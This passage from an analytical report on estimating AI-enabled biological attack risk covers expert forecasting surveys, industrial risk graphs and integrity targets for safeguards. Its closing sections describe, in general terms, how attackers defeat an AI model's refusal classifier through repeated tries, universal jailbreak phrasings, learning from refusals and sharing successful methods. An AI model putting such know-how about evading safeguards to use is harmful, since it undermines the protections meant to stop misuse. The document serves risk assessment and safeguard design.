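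Finally, the number can be the output of a model. Righetti's 1.0% comes from six quantities and a rule for multiplying them, and anyone who uses the same inputs will get about the same answer. It is objective in that sense, but it is a fact about the model. It is a reasonable degree of belief only for someone who accepts the inputs and thinks the model leaves out nothing important.

Engineers' figures also combine counted failures with belief, since the reliability they claim for a safety function rests partly on presumption. But their estimates for valves rest mostly on counted failures, while an estimate for deliberate epidemics has to rest mostly on belief because there are almost no counts.

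### The case against a number

Sceptics can accept that a degree of belief is meaningful and still doubt that anyone's belief about an unprecedented attack is worth much. Experts disagree widely. When Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Someone who saw only the median, 0.3%, could easily mistake it for a measurement.

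In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) object both to the evidence behind the numbers and to who chooses them. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power, held that in a democracy experts measure a risk and society decides how much of it to accept. Drawing on Starr, Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers have taken over both roles. They say developers base their thresholds on hypothetical scenarios, leave words such as "catastrophe" undefined, and use a supposed arms race with China to justify accepting more risk.

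Khlaaf and West criticise developers' frameworks for having no quantitative limits, and offer the table of safety integrity levels (SILs) as an example of proper thresholds. The table doesn't help much with misuse, because choosing a SIL requires the demand rate, which is the quantity in doubt. Khlaaf and West also want developers to assess safety for a specific use in a specific setting. A military targeting system has a specific use and setting, unlike a general-purpose model that strangers might misuse.

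Starr's division of labour is still useful. A legislature could decide to tolerate at most a 0.1% yearly chance of a certain disaster while experts still disagree about whether the chance is 0.01% or 1%. Developers could contribute to the estimate without deciding what is acceptable.

### A forecast that became a fact

The best-known attempt to put numbers on attacks of this kind shows how false authority develops. In late 2004 and early 2005, the US senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 experts on national security and the spread of weapons, and 85 replied. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, published the results:

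| Type of attack, anywhere in the world | Within five years (median; average) | Within ten years (median; average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10%; 16.4% | 20%; 29.2% |
| Biological | 10%; 19.7% | 20%; 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15%; 20.1% | 15%; 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25%; 27.1% | 40%; 39.8% |

Lugar added that the answers suggested a combined risk "as high as 50%" over five years and up to 70% over ten. The questionnaire had no question about combined risk, but CBS News reported the 50% as the experts' own conclusion.

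Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) re-examined the survey in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* and could not reproduce either combined figure. The figures may have been calculated by treating the four risks as independent. On that assumption, the medians imply a 48% chance of at least one attack in five years and 67% in ten, close to Lugar's numbers. But Lugar's report warns against this calculation because the risks are not independent.

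None of the attacks had happened when Booker and colleagues wrote, almost two decades later. This isn't strong evidence against the experts, because their 70% estimate still left a 30% chance of ten years without an attack. For each type of attack taken separately, the experts' average estimates implied that a decade without one was more likely than not.

Booker and colleagues extend the five-year averages to fifteen years and find that each type of attack had roughly a 50% chance of not happening in that time. They call this no better than flipping a coin and rate the experts as poor predictors, but an outcome doesn't refute a forecast that gave it a 50% chance. One of their comparisons also counts only an answer of exactly 0% as correct, so an expert who said 1% would count as wrong. The evidence against the experts is stronger when all four types are considered together. If the types were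 independent and the averages applied throughout, there was only an 8% chance of fifteen years with no attack of any type. However, the experts gave those rates only for the first five years.

The answers themselves are better grounds for doubt. Estimates of the probability of a nuclear attack within ten years ranged from 0% to 100%. The type of weapon and the length of the period together explained only 8% of the variation in the answers, and Booker and colleagues could not explain the rest. They also found that 12.3% of the answers were between 50% and 59%, compared with 4.5% in the band below and 3.7% in the band above. Many people probably wrote 50%, and some may have meant only that they had no idea. Averaging the answers counts theirs as predictions that an attack is as likely as not.

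Lugar had said that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll". Booker and colleagues found that only 14 of 119 later documents that cited it explicitly criticised its methods or results. Another 15 raised doubts but still used the numbers. Only 14 of the 94 documents that quoted figures mentioned how widely the answers varied. One of the survey's organisers told Booker and colleagues that the report had emphasised the percentages because they would attract the most press attention.

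### The case for stating one anyway

The decision whether to adopt a safeguard depends on the probability of an attack, even if the developer refuses to state one. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would halve the yearly chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. A developer that counts all of the damage and rejects the safeguard is acting as if that chance is below 0.002%. A developer that expects to bear only 1% of the damage could reject it at any chance below 0.2%. The decision alone doesn't reveal whether the developer thinks an attack is very unlikely or expects someone else to pay for the damage, but an explicit probability would.

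Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, apply this reasoning to the published safety frameworks of five leading developers. They argue that the developers, by continuing to build more capable models, imply that the remaining risk is acceptable, yet none of the frameworks provides for estimating its probability. They want a number "even if that number is itself a guess". They answer the objection that people would attack any number a developer published by saying that this is largely the purpose of publishing it.

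Collman and colleagues think artificial superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, while Khlaaf and West regard such fears as speculative. Both groups of critics want developers to quantify the risk they are accepting, but disagree about what should count as evidence. Collman and colleagues would include guesses about dangers nobody has identified yet, whereas Khlaaf and West want evidence about a particular system in use.

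Vague words are also impossible to check. Lugar's report also describes the possibility of an attack as "real and increasing over time". That could mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance, and twenty years without an attack would not contradict it. Booker and colleagues could show how much the experts disagreed only because Lugar had asked for percentages. If all 85 had written that the risk was "real", they would have seemed to agree.

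### Forecasts of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* is a more careful survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and protective measures would change that chance.

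The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In a separate scenario, where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. That fell to 0.4%, close to the baseline, if developers also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The survey's summary doesn't include a figure for the 1.5% scenario with these safeguards.

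Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. This should have changed their forecasts. To be consistent, a person who says 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the capability arrives must give it at most a one in five chance of arriving in time, since a higher chance would raise the overall figure. Once it arrives, that person should move to about 1.5%, unless something else has changed.

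Parry and colleagues ran another survey after o3's result, and the median was again 0.3%. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, because the later one had different participants and also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. Still, a fivefold rise should have been visible. Perhaps the first panel overestimated how much the virology test would matter, or the second did not give o3's result much weight. Either way, a planner who had adopted 1.5% when o3 passed the test would have been using an estimate the next panel did not support.

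Neither panel necessarily represents experts in general. According to *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, the institute invited about 1,500 experts to the first survey and told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, and only 3% finished it. People who already worry about the subject may be more willing to spend that much time on it. According to the post, a better source is a 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues, in which 13 of 25 invited biosecurity experts took part. They were seriously concerned about engineered pathogens, and slightly more concerned about natural ones.

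A broader panel answered questions in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. This estimate covers errors in critical infrastructure as well as misuse, so it is not a probability of misuse alone. Participants named cyberattacks, which are usually deliberate, and infrastructure errors among the most likely causes. They placed deliberate use of AI as a weapon in a second tier.

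The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2030. The median estimate was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. An estimate that doesn't state how capable it assumes AI will be could therefore be off by a factor of about twelve for that reason alone.

### Whether anyone can tell 0.3% from 3%

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time. This is hard to check for rare events. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.3% to each of 100 unrelated events and none of them happens. That result fits the forecasts, but it would also occur about 5% of the time if the true chances were all 3%. Ruling out true chances of 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 such forecasts with no event.

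Ordinary scoring does little to show whether forecasts of rare events are accurate. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009, a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009, and a forecast of 30% scores 0.09. A forecaster could therefore be ten times too high on every rare event and barely worsen their overall score in a tournament that consists mostly of everyday questions.

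Researchers have measured forecasters' accuracy on less extreme questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that AI models achieved on three benchmarks, while experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

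Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. Before Hong and colleagues published their trial of novices, Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict the result. The median forecast was that 27% of people with AI models would finish the three central tasks, compared with 12% of people without them. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Superforecasters came closest, at 16% and 8%, while virologists predicted 40% and 30%, though the groups were small. Since forecasters expected too little of AI on benchmarks and too much in the laboratory, shifting all their estimates in one direction would not correct them.

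How accurately people predicted the trial also had little connection with their estimates for the outbreak. The 15 people who predicted the trial best gave a median probability of 0.18% for a large outbreak, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel, a small difference when answers vary by a factor of 200. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median estimate among those 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

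Forecasts of common crimes are much easier to test. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The 2026 panel's median forecast for 2026 was $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, and the FBI's total for that year will show how accurate the panel was. But skill at predicting the growth of fraud may not carry over to a kind of attack that has never happened.

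### One question or many

SaferAI divides an attack into steps and asks experts about each one. It could instead describe an AI model to the same experts and ask how much total damage they expect. The argument for asking directly is that step-by-step models leave out important effects. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more people will try it. As losses grow, victims will spend more on defence and the easiest targets will run out. An expert can allow for these effects in a single judgement, whereas SaferAI's models keep defences constant and treat the factors as independent.

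SaferAI replies that experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about and agreed on them more readily. It also points to studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question into parts improved people's estimates. SaferAI concedes that multiplying the answers may lose any accuracy gained this way. It has not compared the two approaches, partly because questioning human experts about a single scenario took eight weeks and $10,000.

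Agreement on narrow questions can be misleading, however. Suppose two experts agree that, with today's defences, an AI model doubles each attacker's chance of success. One also expects the number of attackers to double, which would quadruple the damage. The other expects better defences to cancel the whole gain. A risk calculation that held defences and the number of attackers fixed would show damage doubling. Neither expert would believe that estimate, even though they agree on the narrow question behind it.

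SaferAI answers that people who disagree about a total may be imagining different attacks. Narrow questions help separate such misunderstandings from real disagreement. A total also doesn't show which step to defend, and finding that step is one of the main reasons for building the model.

The direct question seems at least as good for estimating the overall level of risk, because it allows for crucial effects that the steps leave out. A model has an advantage in comparing safeguards, because its reasoning is visible. Researchers can also use each method to check the other. Righetti's reviewers gave both ranges for each quantity and an overall judgement, and SaferAI wants to use direct estimates to find where its models are unrealistic. For a common crime such as ransomware, researchers could ask one panel for next year's total losses and another for estimates of the steps, and see which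 came closer to reported losses. They couldn't run this test for epidemics, because they would have nothing to compare the answers with.

### Ranges, bands and sets

An analyst who distrusts a single number can give an interval instead, such as 90% confidence that the yearly chance is between 0.01% and 1%. Booker and colleagues recommend asking experts for ranges. To illustrate the benefit, they count every five-year answer below 20% in the Lugar survey as correct, which raises the share of correct answers from 4% to 55%. But by that standard, a range from 0% to 100% would always count as correct. A fair score has to reward narrow ranges as well as accurate ones, as Parry and colleagues' score for the laboratory forecasts does.

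Another option is to use bands that each cover a factor of ten, as safety integrity levels do. Estimates of 0.2% and 0.3% then both fall in the band from 0.1% to 1%, so nobody needs to argue about the difference. A trivial revision can still move an estimate near an edge into another band, and one band may be too narrow for the range of estimates. The middle half of the answers that Parry and colleagues collected covers two whole bands and part of a third.

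A more radical option is a set of probabilities, also called an imprecise probability. The analyst says that any value from 0.01% to 1% is consistent with the evidence and declines to say which values are more likely. Brown and Cox used an uncertainty set of this kind for attacks A and B. The analyst can recommend an action if it is the best choice under every probability in the set. Otherwise, the decision-maker needs some further rule to choose.

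### Two decisions and a hundredfold uncertainty

Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that would cost $1 trillion is between 0.01% and 1%. A government is considering two measures, either of which would halve that chance. Basic customer screening would cost $20 million a year, and a much stricter licensing system $1 billion. These figures are invented.

| Yearly chance of attack | Expected damage avoided per year | Net benefit of screening | Net benefit of licensing |
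|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $50 million | $30 million | −$950 million |
| 0.1% | $500 million | $480 million | −$500 million |
| 1% | $5 billion | $4.98 billion | $4 billion |

Screening is worth its cost at every probability in the range, so the government can adopt it without resolving the hundredfold uncertainty. Licensing is worth its cost only if the probability is above 0.2%, which falls within the range.

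The decision then depends on how the government represents its uncertainty. If it uses the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, 0.1%, it will reject licensing. If it treats the range as a 90% interval from a lognormal distribution, the average chance is about 0.27%, and licensing is narrowly worthwhile. If it uses a set of probabilities, there is no average to calculate. The robust rule of minimising the worst expected loss favours licensing, because at a 1% chance the total cost would be $6 billion a year with licensing and $10 billion without it.

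Budgets are especially sensitive to the probability estimate when they rise in proportion to the risk. Johns Hopkins APL (2024) reviews work that cites the Lugar survey, and quotes a study which noted that 62% of the experts put the chance of a nuclear attack between 10% and 50%. The top of that range would justify five times as much defensive spending as the bottom.

Asking more experts might not settle the licensing decision either. When the panel's median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the laboratory trial, licensing would have gone from worthwhile to exactly break-even. The break-even point is uncertain too. If licensing reduced the chance of an attack by only a tenth instead of half, it would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 1%, and a government sure of the original range would reject it.

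## Rebuilding the risk graph with actor counts and uplift

A risk graph needs only broad ratings, so a probability that is uncertain by a factor of ten or more might still be good enough. Researchers have already adapted schemes like this to deliberate attacks, first for cars and later for AI.

### Two schemes from the car industry

EVITA, a research project on protecting the electronics inside cars, combined the effort an attack needs with the harm it would do. As Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe it, the analyst converts an attack potential score into a feasibility rating from 1 (25 points or more) to 5 (9 points or fewer). The analyst rates severity separately, from 0 to 4, for safety, money, the car's operation and privacy. For safety, the analyst also rates controllability, from C1, where an average driver could avoid an accident, to C4, where nobody could. The analyst then uses a matrix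 to find the risk level for each kind of harm, from R0 to R7+, the level for safety hazards that people are unlikely to accept.

In one example, an attacker sends cars false speed limits. Severity is 2 for safety, 2 for money and 4 for operation, and controllability is C2. Impersonating the road authority has a feasibility of 2, which gives risk levels of R2 for safety, R1 for money and R3 for operation. Interfering with roadside equipment has a feasibility of 5, which gives R5 for safety, R4 for money and R6 for operation. The three-step increase in feasibility raises each risk level by three.

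EVITA rates an attack that needs several steps by its hardest step, and uses the rating of the easiest route if the attacker has a choice. An AI model that made any step except the hardest easier would leave the rating unchanged, which fits the idea of a bottleneck. But ten moderately hard steps get the same rating as one, although far fewer attackers would complete all ten.

EVITA's scale can account for uplift. The imagined AI assistant would lower the score for the attack on a car window's sensor from 24 points to 15, which would raise the attack's feasibility rating from 2 to 3.

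SAHARA, another method for cars, rates the resources and know-how an attack needs and the criticality of the threat, then combines the three ratings into a security level. Neither SAHARA nor EVITA counts attackers. EVITA lists their motives, from insurance fraud to terrorism, but analysts use the list to identify possible attacks, not to estimate how many people would try them.

### Bands for AI

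*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) adapts a US military safety standard to AI, including language models. It rates severity as catastrophic, critical, major or minor, and likelihood as frequent, probable, occasional, remote or improbable. The two ratings form a code such as 2C, which means a critical harm that occurs occasionally. Khlaaf gives this rating to a language model whose biased answers harm some groups.

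"Occasional" is the only likelihood category given a numerical range, and only in that one example, where it means a probability between 0.001 and 0.1 over an unstated period. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods to future work. The top severity category, "catastrophic", already includes a single death, so the scale can't distinguish misuse that kills one person from misuse that kills a million.

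*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) pairs each scenario for a biological attack with a copy in which the attacker uses AI. Each scenario has a consequence and a probability, and the probability is the product of the chances of completing five steps. To show how the method works, Walsh treated the accuracy scores from OpenAI's 2024 trial as chances of success. The average chance of completing all five steps was 0.5% without the chatbot and 1.7% with it. For an attack assumed to kill 100,000 people, expected deaths rise from 500 to 1,700. The trial's differences were not statistically significant, and writing a good plan is much easier than carrying it out, as Walsh acknowledges. The threefold rise therefore mainly shows how small differences at each step grow when an analyst multiplies the five probabilities.

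The most detailed scheme comes from Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They offer this formula as a simplified example of how to break down a scenario:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". Assessors then assign the result to a likelihood level. Levels LL-8 to LL-1 each cover a factor of ten. LL-8 is for a chance of at least 10% within the period under assessment, and LL-1 is for a chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. LL-0 is for chances below one in a trillion, so the scale has no level for chances between one in a trillion and one in 100 million.

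The severity levels are wider, and they get wider towards the top:

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

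The $40 billion is probably a misprint for $400 billion, since the other figures in the first five rows all equal $10 million per death. A matrix combines likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

Righetti's estimate for a deliberate epidemic shows how sensitive these schemes are to uplift. Multiplied by hand, it gave a yearly probability of 0.17% without the AI model and 1.4% with it, for an epidemic that would kill about 2.5 million people. On the scales of Wisakanto and colleagues, the severity is 4 in both cases, but the likelihood rises from LL-6 to LL-7 and the risk level from 6 to 7. The medians from Righetti's reviewers, 0.1% and 0.6%, both fall in LL-6, so a sixfold increase would leave the risk level at 6. If Khlaaf's "occasional" means a yearly probability, the code stays at 1C even with the eightfold increase.

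Probabilities also can't exceed 100%, which makes them unsuitable for common crimes. At least one AI-assisted fraud a year is certain whether there are a thousand or a million, so both cases belong in LL-8. A rate of attempts per year doesn't have this limit.

### An illustrative graph

The following graph is illustrative, and nobody uses it in practice. It keeps the four ratings from the plant version but changes what they measure.

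| Rating | In a plant | For misuse | Bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand rate (W) | How often a year the safety function must act | Number of capable actors × yearly chance that any one of them tries | W1: under 0.1; W2: 0.1 to 1; W3: 1 to 10 |
| Exposure (F) | Share of the time people are in the danger zone | Share of would-be attackers who can use the model | FA: under 10%; FB: 10% or more |
| Avoidance (P) | Whether people could escape or stop the event | Share of capable attempts that get past detection and the remaining bottlenecks | PA: under 10%; PB: 10% or more |
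| Consequence (C) | Expected deaths, with a top band of "above 1" | Expected deaths per completed attack, in powers of ten | C0: 1 to 10; C1: 10 to 100; and so on up to C9 |

W uses the same bands as the plant graph, with the calibration factor, D, set to 1. Each band is represented by its upper limit, so W1 is 0.1 attempts a year, W2 is 1 and W3 is 10. F and P are each either 0.1 or 1. Calibration also requires a tolerable frequency. Suppose a government will accept a C5 attack, with between 100,000 and a million expected deaths, once in 1,000 years. This limit is invented, and a real one would be a political decision. The tolerable frequency is ten times lower for each step up the consequence scale and ten times higher for each step down.

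The graph then gives the factor by which further protection would have to reduce the frequency of attacks:

required reduction = W × F × P / tolerable frequency

In a plant, an engineer would convert this factor into a safety integrity level.

### One case, before and after uplift

For W, the rounded inputs from Righetti give these yearly attempts by people who could do the laboratory work:

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others | Total |
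|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI model | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| With the AI model | 0.018 | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.190 |

The totals are higher than the 0.0087 and 0.0688 in the earlier hand calculation because that calculation left out people who would fail at practical obstacles such as avoiding detection. Here those obstacles are counted under avoidance, so including them in W too would count them twice. The rate rises from one attempt every 59 years to about one every five years, which moves W from W1 to W2.

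The other ratings stay the same. Righetti assumes no new safeguards, so exposure is FB. Of these attempts, 51% would overcome the practical obstacles without the model and 36% with it, and both shares are rated PB. One release in five would cause an epidemic, so a release would kill 500,000 people on average, which is rated C5.

The required reduction is therefore 0.1 / 0.001 = 100 without the model and 1 / 0.001 = 1,000 with it. Multiplying the original figures instead of the band limits gives about 9 and 69. The graph shows a tenfold increase, close to the roughly eightfold increase from the original figures, but it overstates both required reductions more than tenfold because it uses the upper limit of every band.

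The plant's own consequence scale would have been useless here because its top band starts at one expected death. With the fictional company's limit of one such event in a million years, an attempt every 59 years and an attempt every five years would both lead to the same cell of the graph, marked "b", where no single safety function is enough.

Even the one-class rise in W depends on the intent rates, which are uncertain by at least a factor of a hundred. Both cases would be W1 if all the rates were ten times lower, and they would be W2 and W3 if the rates were ten times higher.

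### A factor that could go in two places

The case above counts the one-in-five chance of an epidemic as part of the consequence, because the plant graph does the same with a person's chance of being killed. An analyst could just as reasonably count it as a remaining bottleneck. The consequence is then 2.5 million deaths, or C6, and the tolerable frequency falls to once in 10,000 years. Avoidance becomes 51% × 20% = 10.2% (PB) without the model and 36% × 20% = 7.2% (PA) with it.

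The AI model now raises W by one class and lowers P by one class, so the required reduction is 1,000 with or without the model, and the graph does not reflect an eightfold increase in risk. The increase would show if practical success for graduates and others were 26%, the figure in some of Righetti's tables, instead of the 33% in the summary. Avoidance would then be PA both with and without the model, and the required reduction would rise from 100 to 1,000.

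Finer bands would make such accidents smaller, but avoidance would still appear to improve because the model brings in people who are worse at avoiding detection and at other practical tasks. An analyst who looked at avoidance alone might conclude that the model had made the world slightly safer.

### Ratings that move together

A plant engineer can usually rate how often pressure rises without considering whether people could escape, but uplift makes the ratings depend on each other. In Righetti's figures, the increase in ability alone would multiply the number of attempts by 6.1, and the increase in intent alone would multiply it by 1.5. If these effects were independent, their combined factor would be about 9. Righetti's combined factor is 11, because the groups that gain the most ability are also the ones whose intent rises.

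Righetti's simulations show the same effect on a larger scale. Raising the share of STEM graduates who could do the laboratory work to 10% leaves the median estimate of expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising their intent to one attempt per million people per year leaves it below 33,000. Making both changes raises the estimate above 100,000.

A model can change the consequence too. In another scenario, Righetti supposes that a model also helps discover new viruses that could cause an epidemic. The chance that a release spreads rises from 20% to 30%, and deaths from an epidemic rise from 2.5 million to 10 million. Expected deaths per release therefore rise from 500,000 to 3 million, which moves the case from C5 to C6.

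Some of the links can reduce risk. Walsh points out that an attacker who chooses a more harmful agent may find it harder to obtain, and that a more severe outbreak may provoke a stronger public health response. A single tree can't represent these links, but an analyst can rate two complete scenarios, one with the model and one without, and let every rating differ between them.

### Exposure is not a multiplier

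Halving the time people spend in a plant's danger zone halves the risk, because the accident can't harm them when they are outside it. Would-be attackers without access to an AI model can still attack. If 1% of them could use the model, multiplying by that fraction, as one would for a plant, would give 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.0019 attempts a year. That is far fewer than the 0.017 expected if the model did not exist, so restricting the model would appear to prevent attacks that never depended on it.

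Exposure should therefore apply only to the attempts that the model adds:

attempts per year = 0.017 + F × (0.19 − 0.017)

The result is 0.034 attempts a year with 10% access and 0.019 with 1% access. Both are W1, so in this case a real restriction would return the rating to its level before the model.

But the formula assumes that the people with access are a random sample of everyone who might attack. Suppose a developer offers the model only to people with biology PhDs, who are less than 0.1% of the people in Righetti's three groups. The formula gives almost no increase, but in the table of attempts, attempts by PhDs double from 0.009 to 0.018 and the total rises by half, to 0.026. That is still much better than public release, but an analyst needs to know which people have access as well as how many.

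### Many models and many routes

Like an attack feasibility rating, W can go out of date as AI models improve. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to record whether they are assessing a single version of a model or a whole series that includes future versions. Readers can then see when an assessment no longer applies, but anyone who rates a whole series has to guess what its later models will be able to do.

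A better safeguard against outdated ratings is to write down what would change them. If Righetti's other inputs stayed the same, W would exceed 0.1 once about 15% of STEM graduates could do the laboratory work, or about 7% if their intent had doubled. A developer could compare the results of each new uplift trial with those figures.

Using a separate graph for each model can also hide a gradual rise in attempts. Suppose each new release increases the number of attempts by 30%, starting from 0.017 a year. The first six releases all stay in W1, and the seventh reaches 0.107, which is W2. A regulator who acted only on changes of class would ignore the first six developers and penalise the seventh, even though its model added the same percentage as the others. Rating all available models together, against a fixed baseline with no models, would show the whole rise but not how to divide responsibility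 for it.

The same problem arises with scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest risk level among the scenarios in each group, so that milder ones don't dilute it. This sensibly draws attention to the worst case, but it doesn't account for the scenarios' combined frequency. Twenty scenarios with 0.05 attempts a year each would all be W1, although together they amount to one attempt a year. An analyst could divide the tolerable frequency among the scenarios, as Wass did for plants, but there is no agreed list of misuse scenarios, and splitting one scenario into two would halve the limit for each.

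Attackers can also move between scenarios. Suppose a safeguard cuts attempts by one route from 0.19 a year to 0.019, and there are 0.05 a year by a second route. If the routes are rated separately, the first falls from W2 to W1 and the total seems to drop by 71%. But if half of the people who gave up on the first route try the second, attempts by the second rise to about 0.136 a year, which is W2, and the total drops by only 36%. EVITA's rule of rating a goal by its easiest route avoids part of this error. The equivalent here is to draw one graph for everyone who wants to cause a certain kind of harm, whichever route they take.

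### What the graph can still do

Crude bands can still put scenarios in the right order if the gaps between the scenarios are large. Two scenarios might have the same exposure and consequence, but one has 0.11 attempts a year, of which 11% succeed, and the other has 0.09, of which 90% succeed. The graph rates the first as ten times worse because it falls in W2 and the second in W1, although the second has almost seven times as many successful attacks a year. Rounding into bands can't reverse a gap of a hundredfold or more, as long as the higher-rated scenario isn't in an open-ended bottom band such as W1 or PA. Errors in the estimates could still reverse a gap of that size.

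The tree also lets an analyst change one input at a time. In the epidemic case, uplift in ability accounts for most of the rise in attempts, and most of the additional attempts come from STEM graduates. A developer who wanted to reduce the risk would therefore learn more from a trial with graduates than from one with experienced virologists. Intent adds less to the rise but much more to the uncertainty about the baseline number of attempts, so research on intent would do more to establish whether the risk was tolerable before the model became available.

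Two analysts who disagree about a result can identify which of their assumptions differ. For example, one may have assumed that intent doubles when success becomes more likely, and the other that it stays the same. Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to write down their assumptions and evidence, and how far the result would change if an assumption were wrong. They also ask team members to make separate estimates first, then compare their reasoning wherever the estimates differ widely. The team then keeps the highest estimate that someone can still justify, which guards against complacency but pushes the final ratings upwards.

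The risk graph may be most useful for what it already does in industrial plants, picking out the few cases that need closer study. Murray and colleagues describe the range of scenarios in Wisakanto and colleagues' framework as potentially overwhelming. Rough ratings could remove the clearly minor scenarios. For the rest, an analyst who has a number for every branch should multiply the numbers directly, since sorting them into bands first saves little work and can hide an eightfold change.

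## Whether integrity targets can be set against an adversary

In the illustrative graph, the frequency of attacks with the AI model available had to fall by a factor of 1,000. A plant engineer would achieve that reduction with a safety function that fails once in 1,000 demands, at the strict end of SIL 2. A developer could similarly require a classifier to let through at most one harmful request in 1,000. This might not reduce attacks by the same factor, because an attacker whose request fails can try again, whereas a pressure surge tests a valve only once.

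### Repeated tries

If each try has a chance q of getting through, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries gets through is

1 − (1 − q)^n

For q = 0.001, this gives:

| Number of tries | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

An attacker can write a program that sends 10,000 requests. To keep that attacker's overall chance of success to 1%, the safeguard could let through no more than one request in a million, which is ten times stricter than the limit of SIL 4. Testers would need to see about three million requests blocked in a row to claim that figure with 95% confidence.

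The failure rate per hour that engineers use for frequent demands doesn't solve this, because an attacker, unlike a plant, chooses how many demands to make. A developer may therefore gain as much by limiting tries as by blocking more of them. If each blocked try had a one in ten chance of permanently ending the attacker's access, the chance of ever getting through would be about 1%, however persistent the attacker was. Doubling the chance of a ban would then help about as much as halving q, as long as banned people couldn't open new accounts.

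### Why tries are not independent

An average failure rate of one in 1,000 could mean that every request has the same small chance of getting through, or that one phrasing in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. A test that used each phrasing once would give the same average in both cases. If every request has the same chance, one success brings an attacker no closer to the next, but an attacker who finds a phrasing that always works can keep using it, as with a universal jailbreak.

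That second case is a systematic failure, so the arithmetic of random failures is a poor guide to the failures that matter most here.

Attackers also learn from refusals. If the first attempt had a 0.001 chance of success and each failure raised the chance of the next by 0.001, the chance of success within 50 attempts would be 73%. If the attempts were independent, each with a 0.001 chance, it would be 5%.

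Sharing a successful method has a larger effect. Suppose 100 attackers each make ten independent tries, with a probability of success of q = 0.001 per try. If they work alone, each has a 1% chance of getting through, so on average one does. If the first to succeed publishes the method, there is a 63% chance that all 100 get through, and the expected number of successful attackers rises from 1 to 63. Testing the classifier beforehand would give the same result in both cases.

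### A target from industrial accidents

Even with a better measure of safeguards, a developer would still need to know how much protection is enough. The benchmark that Wass used for chemical plants comes from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. By that benchmark, an accident killing 50 or more people at one site is intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. The figure originated with a group of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable after improvements and discussion in Parliament.

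HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, extends the benchmark by letting the limit fall in inverse proportion to the number of deaths:

highest tolerable frequency per year = (1 / 5,000) × (50 / deaths) = 0.01 / deaths

An accident killing 500 people would then be intolerable if it happened more often than once in 50,000 years. For the epidemic Righetti describes, with 2.5 million deaths, the limit would be once in 250 million years, or four in a billion per year.

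| Righetti's estimate | Yearly probability | Reduction needed to meet the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI model | 0.15% | 375,000 |
| With it | 1.05% | 2.6 million |
| With it, bottom of the 90% interval | 0.15% | 375,000 |
| With it, top of the 90% interval | 12.75% | 32 million |

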